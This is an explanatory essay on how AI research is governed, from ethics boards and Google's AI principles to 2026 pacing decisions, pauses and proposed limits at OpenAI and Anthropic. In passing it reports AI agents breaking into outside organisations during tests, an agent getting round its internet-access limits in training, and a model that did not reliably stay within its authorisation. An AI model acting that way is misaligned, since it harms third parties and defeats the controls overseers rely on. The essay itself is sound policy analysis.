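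One case in the letter shows that a willing team and an attentive board may still not know what to do. Researchers planning an AI system to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised that someone could use it to find poisons. The board asked for stronger safeguards than the team had proposed. The team consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, and decided that the existing guidance was inadequate. It then went back to the board, which began to develop its own guidance.

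| Device | When it applies | Who has to follow it | Penalty for ignoring it | Does it cover effects on society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code | Throughout a career | ACM members | Expulsion from the ACM | Yes |
| Institutional review board | Before research on people begins | Mainly researchers with federal funding | The study can't go ahead, and the institution may lose federal money | No |
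| Stanford's review | Before the grant is paid | Applicants to participating grant programmes | No grant | Yes |

Stanford's board reviews research earlier than a conference does and has a wider remit than an ordinary review board, but it can only influence people who want the grant. Larger public funders could copy the method. Prunkl and colleagues found that American, British and European funders already ask applicants about the impact of their research, but word the question in a way that gives applicants little incentive to mention harm. The Stanford letter proposed that the National Science Foundation ask about harms as well as benefits.

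### Google's principles, council and paper review

A company has much more control over its researchers than the ACM or a grant panel does, because it pays them and owns what they make. Its principles can therefore be effective as long as the company keeps them.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The company said it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas.

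The pledge had some effect. That October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. But the military had other suppliers. The software company Palantir took on work for Project Maven, so Google's refusal mostly shifted the work to another company.

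In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on AI ethics. The members included a philosopher, a former diplomat and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove the Heritage president because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. One member declined to serve, and Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it. Because the council's role was only advisory, it would have had less power over Google than the employees had shown.

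The next dispute was over a paper that Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote in 2020 with colleagues inside and outside the company. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that ever larger language models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudices from the web, and could mislead people with fluent text. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked who had reviewed it, and she set conditions for staying at Google. In December Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her.

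Google's Jeff Dean said that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the team had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. Colleagues replied that Google didn't normally enforce the two-week rule. The paper later passed peer review and appeared at a conference in March 2021. Google may have had honest objections to its quality, but outsiders couldn't judge the internal review because the reviewers were anonymous and worked for a company whose products the paper criticised. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", and that a manager had told researchers to strike a positive tone in another paper.

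Google's process was a review norm, but in this case it delayed a warning about large language models while the company kept building them. A reviewer who works for the developer may find it hard to separate harm to the public from harm to the business.

In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles, a change that required no outside body's agreement. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. The new principles still refer to human oversight and international law.

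The pledge had some force, since it lasted for more than six years and Google drew some criticism for publicly breaking it. But the company withdrew it when rivalry had made it harder to keep, which is also when such a promise would matter most. A safety framework, a company's published rules on the safeguards a model needs before training or release, has the same weakness if the company can rewrite it alone.

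### Boards with a veto

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that ethics reviewers need the power to say no. They focus on military uses of AI and think current procedures spread responsibility so widely that everyone can blame someone else. Institutions that refuse military money lose out to those that accept it. The researchers also share the worry that ethics statements can replace real changes.

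One proposal is for boards that could block the transfer or deployment of research when it meets conditions set in advance, such as a credible risk of military use or a breach of international law. The boards would decide collectively, allow appeals, and protect people who object from retaliation. Members of the communities most exposed to surveillance or attack would have as much power as the technical experts. Universities could write this veto into their contracts, and funders could make it a condition of their grants.

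The paper includes a simple model of why responsibility fades as more people share it. With six actors and the paper's default numbers, only about 13% of the responsibility can be enforced (0.95⁵ ÷ 6). The model assumes that any veto raises this to 100%, so it isn't evidence that a real board would work.

Experience with company ethics boards suggests that a vote is not enough to steer a company's decisions. The American company Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, had an ethics board that could only advise. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced plans for them anyway. Nine board members resigned, and Axon put the plan on hold. Resigning publicly gave the members more influence than voting had, but it also ended their role on the board.

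OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor, and Altman was back within five days, with a mostly new board. A board's legal authority gives it much less control if the staff and the main investor can ruin the company in response.

Institutional review boards have a stronger veto because federal regulations protect it. University officials can't approve a study that a board has rejected, though they may reject one that it has approved. Sahoo and colleagues also cite nuclear inspections as a precedent, but inspectors can only report violations, not stop them. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

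A veto also has drawbacks. A board may refuse too much, for the same reason drug regulators sometimes do, and whoever appoints its members can use it for their own purposes. Sahoo and colleagues would leave inquiry and publication free and apply the veto only to later uses. This protects academic freedom but would let a company train a more capable model before anyone could object.

### The research exemption in EU law

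Legislation can bind a company that would otherwise change its own rules, but the European Union's AI Act mostly exempts research. It doesn't apply to AI developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom and avoid holding back innovation.

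For most academic projects this is sensible, because a system that never leaves the laboratory usually harms nobody. It is less reassuring for frontier models if some of the danger comes from what they can do during testing or from somebody stealing them. The Act makes a partial exception in practice. The developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will pass 10²⁵ computing operations, but doesn't need the Commission's permission to train it.

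Funding requirements fill part of the gap. According to *Thorny Roses*, every EU-funded project goes through an ethics review, so a university team may face questions about work that the AI Act exempts. A company that pays for its own research doesn't have to go through that review.

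## Safety decisions and pacing proposals at AI companies

Grant panels and ethics boards have little control over a company that pays for its own research. The company's decisions to train, delay or release a frontier model depend mostly on its own safety framework. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on safety grounds and asked for limits that would also bind their rivals.

### How a decision gets made

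Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test each new model for dangerous ability in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. They rate the ability High if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models with a High rating need safeguards before release, and those with a Critical rating also need them during development.

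An internal safety group at OpenAI reviews the test results and the proposed safeguards, then makes a recommendation. Sam Altman, or someone he names, decides whether to go ahead, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. Everyone in this chain either works for the company or sits on its board.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's slowdown that August to the Hugging Face break-in and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be Critical at cyberattacks.

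OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had settled the model's risk rating. This would have wasted time if the concern had proved false, but waiting for proof would have meant running a dangerous model without the safeguards designed for it. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. Two days later, it began releasing the model, with the strongest cyber abilities reserved for a small group of testers. The rating changed the terms of the release and delayed some of the work, but didn't prevent the release.

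OpenAI is also revising its safety framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The people who apply the framework may also have changed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the dispute matters because it concerns who prepares the evidence that Altman sees.

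### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with a stronger promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

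Anthropic dropped that pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company that falls behind can't do much for safety. It turned some of its stricter standards, including one for protecting models from theft, into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not lower any safeguard already in place. In exchange, it promised to provide regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of non-binding safety goals, and to match any rival's safeguard that works better at a similar cost.

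Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This roughly matches the race models, in which the leader takes more care when its lead is larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The employee who led the February revision defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for people's impression that it had committed to pausing alone. A critic replying to the post on another forum, LessWrong, objects that the old text really was unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change.

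Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared such commitments to the rough first version of a product, which a company tries out and keeps improving. He thought critics should worry less about the commitments' lack of rigour and more about whether companies revise them often. That is reasonable for a new field, where a rule written in 2023 may well require the wrong test. But it also means outsiders should read a framework as what the company intends under present conditions. Anthropic gave up its pledge when competition had made it a disadvantage, as Google did with its principles on weapons.

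OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly admit that it is changing its requirements, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. The clause relies on the argument that another developer has already done the damage. If every company adopted it, the least careful developer's safeguards would determine how far the others could lower theirs.

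### What OpenAI held back

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the August pause. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August. Researchers also had to stop work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and could resume each kind of work only after the company had assessed it.

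OpenAI said the new requirements had caused significant costs and delays. Monitoring alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the model activity it covers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious monitoring alert is false, they should pause the activity. Amelia Glaese, who runs research and safety at OpenAI, told reporters that people would be unable to proceed until they met the standard, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

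Despite the improvements, there was another incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause on all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on their use with tools. The Press Trust of India reported that the September incident triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, mention the pause in the past tense. They say it came at "a real competitive cost" but do not give its length or quantify the cost.

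On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. By late November OpenAI was publishing figures for GPT-6.2, so it seems to have dropped one version and continued with the next.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026 because it thought the model too dangerous for the public. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account by a software engineer. The newsletter also reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day in April when Anthropic announced it.

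On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

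Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. The company now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers with tightly restricted access. It has also dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

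Moving so many people probably matters more than delaying the run. Smaller research projects have continued, and a later run benefits from what they discover. If methods improve as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, a run that starts six weeks late achieves about as much as a November run would have with 13% more computing.

| Held back | Trigger | Length | Disclosed cost | What outsiders could check |
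|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Danger of misuse | February to June | Much of a lead of several months | The release date, but not when the model was ready |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August | Hugging Face break-in, Astra's possible rating | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Delays, 20% more computing for monitored work | Outside reports on the break-in, but not on the pause |
| OpenAI's training and testing, September | Agents evading restrictions | Not published | "Real competitive cost" | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
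| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed internal tests | Release dropped | None given | That no release took place |
| Anthropic's pretraining | None, by its account | At least six weeks | Staff moved to safety work | A disclosure to investors, but neither start date |

Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

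Most of these decisions came after something had gone wrong or a test had found a problem. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic's pretraining delay is the exception, which makes it the best evidence that a leading company will slow down before an accident forces it to, although it is also the hardest of these decisions to verify.

### What outside evaluators can see

Putting someone inside the company is the obvious way to verify such claims. In the first of his two essays on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that the evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated practices, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and the finished product. OpenAI promised to do the same.

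The research organisation METR has given the fullest demonstration so far of what reviewers can learn with access to an AI company's internal data. Its staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that around 80% of the acceleration probably came from the company's own use of AI. Nobody without internal access could have made these estimates. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about material they can't see.

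In a critique of Amodei's second essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully kept its promise. Even a company with nothing shameful to hide has trade secrets, and full access turned out to be expensive and inconvenient. The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine points out that one of METR's funders, Open Philanthropy, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

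An evaluator with good access could settle some questions about the six-week delay. Records from the computer cluster would show whether pretraining had begun, and old planning documents would show whether anyone had really intended to start in November. The company still decides whether security is good enough to start in January, which is a matter of judgement. Embedded evaluators can report a problem but cannot stop a training run.

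Anthropic has slightly expanded the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Since April, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the trust may request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

### Asking for a brake

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories say that society may need the option to slow down, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. They do not yet call for a slowdown.

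The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, who have more influence over the speed of AI research than almost anyone. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the list had grown to 1,224 names when OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing a mechanism themselves, before the government got involved.

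Amodei's September essay proposed such a mechanism. The steps after the evaluators were common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

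In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. Three years later, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk doubted that research itself would slow but thought companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent accidents like those of July and September, which happened during testing and training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, therefore covers research and internal use as well as release.

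### A wait before each model helps build the next

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, gives more detail on what a law should require. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the power to block models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards.

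The speed limit is the most original proposal. Companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and Amodei fears that each model will come to build its successor without human involvement or understanding. He proposes that a significantly more capable model should not work on improving future models for its first 60 to 90 days, while human researchers study it. A government agency could extend this period. Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day version on its own models, but can still use a new model for safety and security research immediately.

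Research continues during the wait because the company still has its older models. Suppose a new model would make research 25% faster. In 14 days without it, researchers do what would have taken them 11.2 days with it, so a 14-day wait delays them by 2.8 days. If the new model would double their speed, the same wait delays them by seven days, and a 75-day wait delays them by more than five weeks. The rule has little effect while AI helps only a little, but it slows research more as AI does more of the work. In the extreme case where a model could design its successor almost instantly, a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit the company to four to six generations a year.

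Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, estimates the effect with a much fuller model from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. If every company waited 60 to 90 days from January 2027, AI able to automate all AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. Waiting 14 days would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians from very wide ranges.

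Lifland also assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. A real rule would have to define "significantly greater capabilities", and a company could stay below that threshold by updating a model in many small steps. The rule would also have to define safety research, since a method for finding a model's mistakes can also make the model better. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic is checking its 14 days, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety research.

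### Limits based on perplexity

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested that companies agree not to train models beyond a certain score until they can monitor them well enough.

The score, log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text during pretraining. It is the average of −ln *p* over text the model hasn't seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token (a small piece of text) before reading it. A lower score is better. OpenAI's main test uses its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on it, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing striking results in mathematics about 0.76. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

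Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. That uncertainty is part of his case for using perplexity, because a company can test only for dangers it has thought of, whereas perplexity may indicate that a model is about to differ from all earlier ones. Limits on computing power, the usual alternative, don't account for improvements in method, while a perplexity limit would cover those that improve pretraining.

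The measure has serious problems, several of which Pachocki lists himself.

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln *p* add up to 76 for each. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.76, while one that divides it into 110 scores 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would restrict Anthropic first. Dividing the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens would correct this.

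Scores also depend on the test text. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test.

A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't measure the effects of training done after pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the progress in that time came from teaching models to reason at length, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it.

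Companies could also cheat on a limit based on scores. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, thinks a developer could easily worsen a model's score while hardly affecting the abilities the developer cares about. He would rather limit the research itself, because a company that stops at an agreed score can keep discovering better methods and use them all as soon as the limit ends.

Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Altman and Brockman say that passing the limit should depend on monitorability, roughly how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. OpenAI still made a concession by publishing its scores, since they show competitors where it stands. Anthropic had not published its own scores by early December. Mowshowitz thinks it may have a legal reason, because American securities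 rules restrict what a newly listed company can say.

### What governments have added

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Altman says companies also agreed under the accord to set safety standards, and he hopes perplexity will be part of that discussion.

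California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, which Anthropic backed. In June the company also proposed mandatory outside audits, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. They would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Each would have to hire an independent evaluator and publish a risk report at least every six months.

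In October, however, a draft federal bill Anthropic had been showing to Congress leaked. Tech Trenches reports that it would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Two days later, an Anthropic employee said the company would change the part about state law, and Amodei wrote in a November essay that states should be free to go further in most areas. The public will be better able to judge the company's sincerity once there is a bill with his five principles.

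The federal government can act quickly on AI without first creating a new institution. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department cited national security one Friday in June when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order limited who could use those models but did nothing to slow the development of the next ones.

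### Who would gain

Critics on the right and left suspect that pacing would protect the leading companies. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the worry that a slowdown would consolidate their power while others try to catch up. *The American Conservative* raises the concern that new companies couldn't afford the rules. If a developer with $500 million in revenue had to pay what Anthropic pays Accenture, about $200 million a year, it would spend 40% of its revenue.

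A smaller company would need fewer evaluators, and one below Anthropic's proposed thresholds would need none. A limit that applies only at the frontier might help challengers, because the leaders would have to wait while others caught up. The objection is stronger against rules with high fixed costs, such as audits, than against waiting periods. A company's financial interest in a proposal also doesn't show that the proposal is wrong, since the race models imply that competitors can honestly want a rule that restrains them all.

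The timing has added to the suspicion. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay, and they rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared. Tech Trenches takes the rise to mean that investors saw no cost in the delay, but concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. Investors also already knew about the delay, because the company's 26 October prospectus had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to its business.

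That disclosure is the best evidence that the delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. It doesn't show how much changed, though. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another expects that an insider would expose a fake delay. A better safeguard would be for companies to give evaluators their training schedules in advance, so that any later delay could be measured against them.

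### Rivals, China and the size of the steps

A competitor may also overtake a company that waits. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that size over China. He would protect the remaining lead with tighter controls on chip exports and better security against theft.

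Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Trump rejected the September proposal, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep the country out of global governance (Alberto quotes both in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A plan that relies on cutting off China's supply of chips makes it harder to ask for China's cooperation later.

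Lifland accepts that the American lead is limited and concludes that Amodei's plan is far too small. He thinks it will take many years, not one or two, to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. If so, a lead of under a year is too short, and the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show that America was serious, then negotiate. If China refused, he would have America resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

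Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not develop AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Much of the disagreement is about whether that last belief is right. Waiting periods and audits in one country might provide enough time if safety takes an extra year or two of work, but if it takes a decade, they would use up America's lead without solving the problem. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to succeed, or how he would recognise in time that he was wrong.

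Lifland still welcomes the 14-day experiment, partly because it gives companies practice at withholding their best model from their own researchers. A company that has never done this for two weeks is unlikely to manage three months.

### Choice within a lead

Companies' decisions in 2026 suggest that competition still leaves them some choice. OpenAI stopped valuable training runs and gave up a release. Anthropic kept its best model from most customers for months, then postponed the next one even though no accident had forced it to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its principles, and Amodei cited the Mythos delay and other costly decisions in response.

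But each delay was short enough for the company to survive. Anthropic's six-week delay was shorter than its lead of a few months, and it came after OpenAI had lost time to its own problems that autumn. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 went on sale between the first essay and the second. The prospectus stated that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as a year ago, the company could lose six weeks of a year and still make as much progress in the other 46 as it used to make in 92.

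This is what one would expect from a company that valued safety but also believed, as Anthropic reportedly said after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Competition determines how much time the company can spare, and the company chooses how to use it. A leader that cares about safety will use that time differently from one that doesn't, but any leader has less of it whenever a rival catches up.

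These decisions are also not deliberate choices by society. Altman and Brockman write that society must answer the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Altman calls this a very deep question in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). So far, a few executives have answered the more immediate question of when to continue, using rules they can rewrite and evidence the public mostly can't see.

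Anthropic may face a clearer test in January if its security and alignment work is behind schedule and OpenAI or Google has just released a better model. Extending the delay would then hurt Anthropic much more than the first six weeks did. Inadequate safeguards alone would have required a pause under the policy it had until February 2026, but it can now also take its rivals into account.
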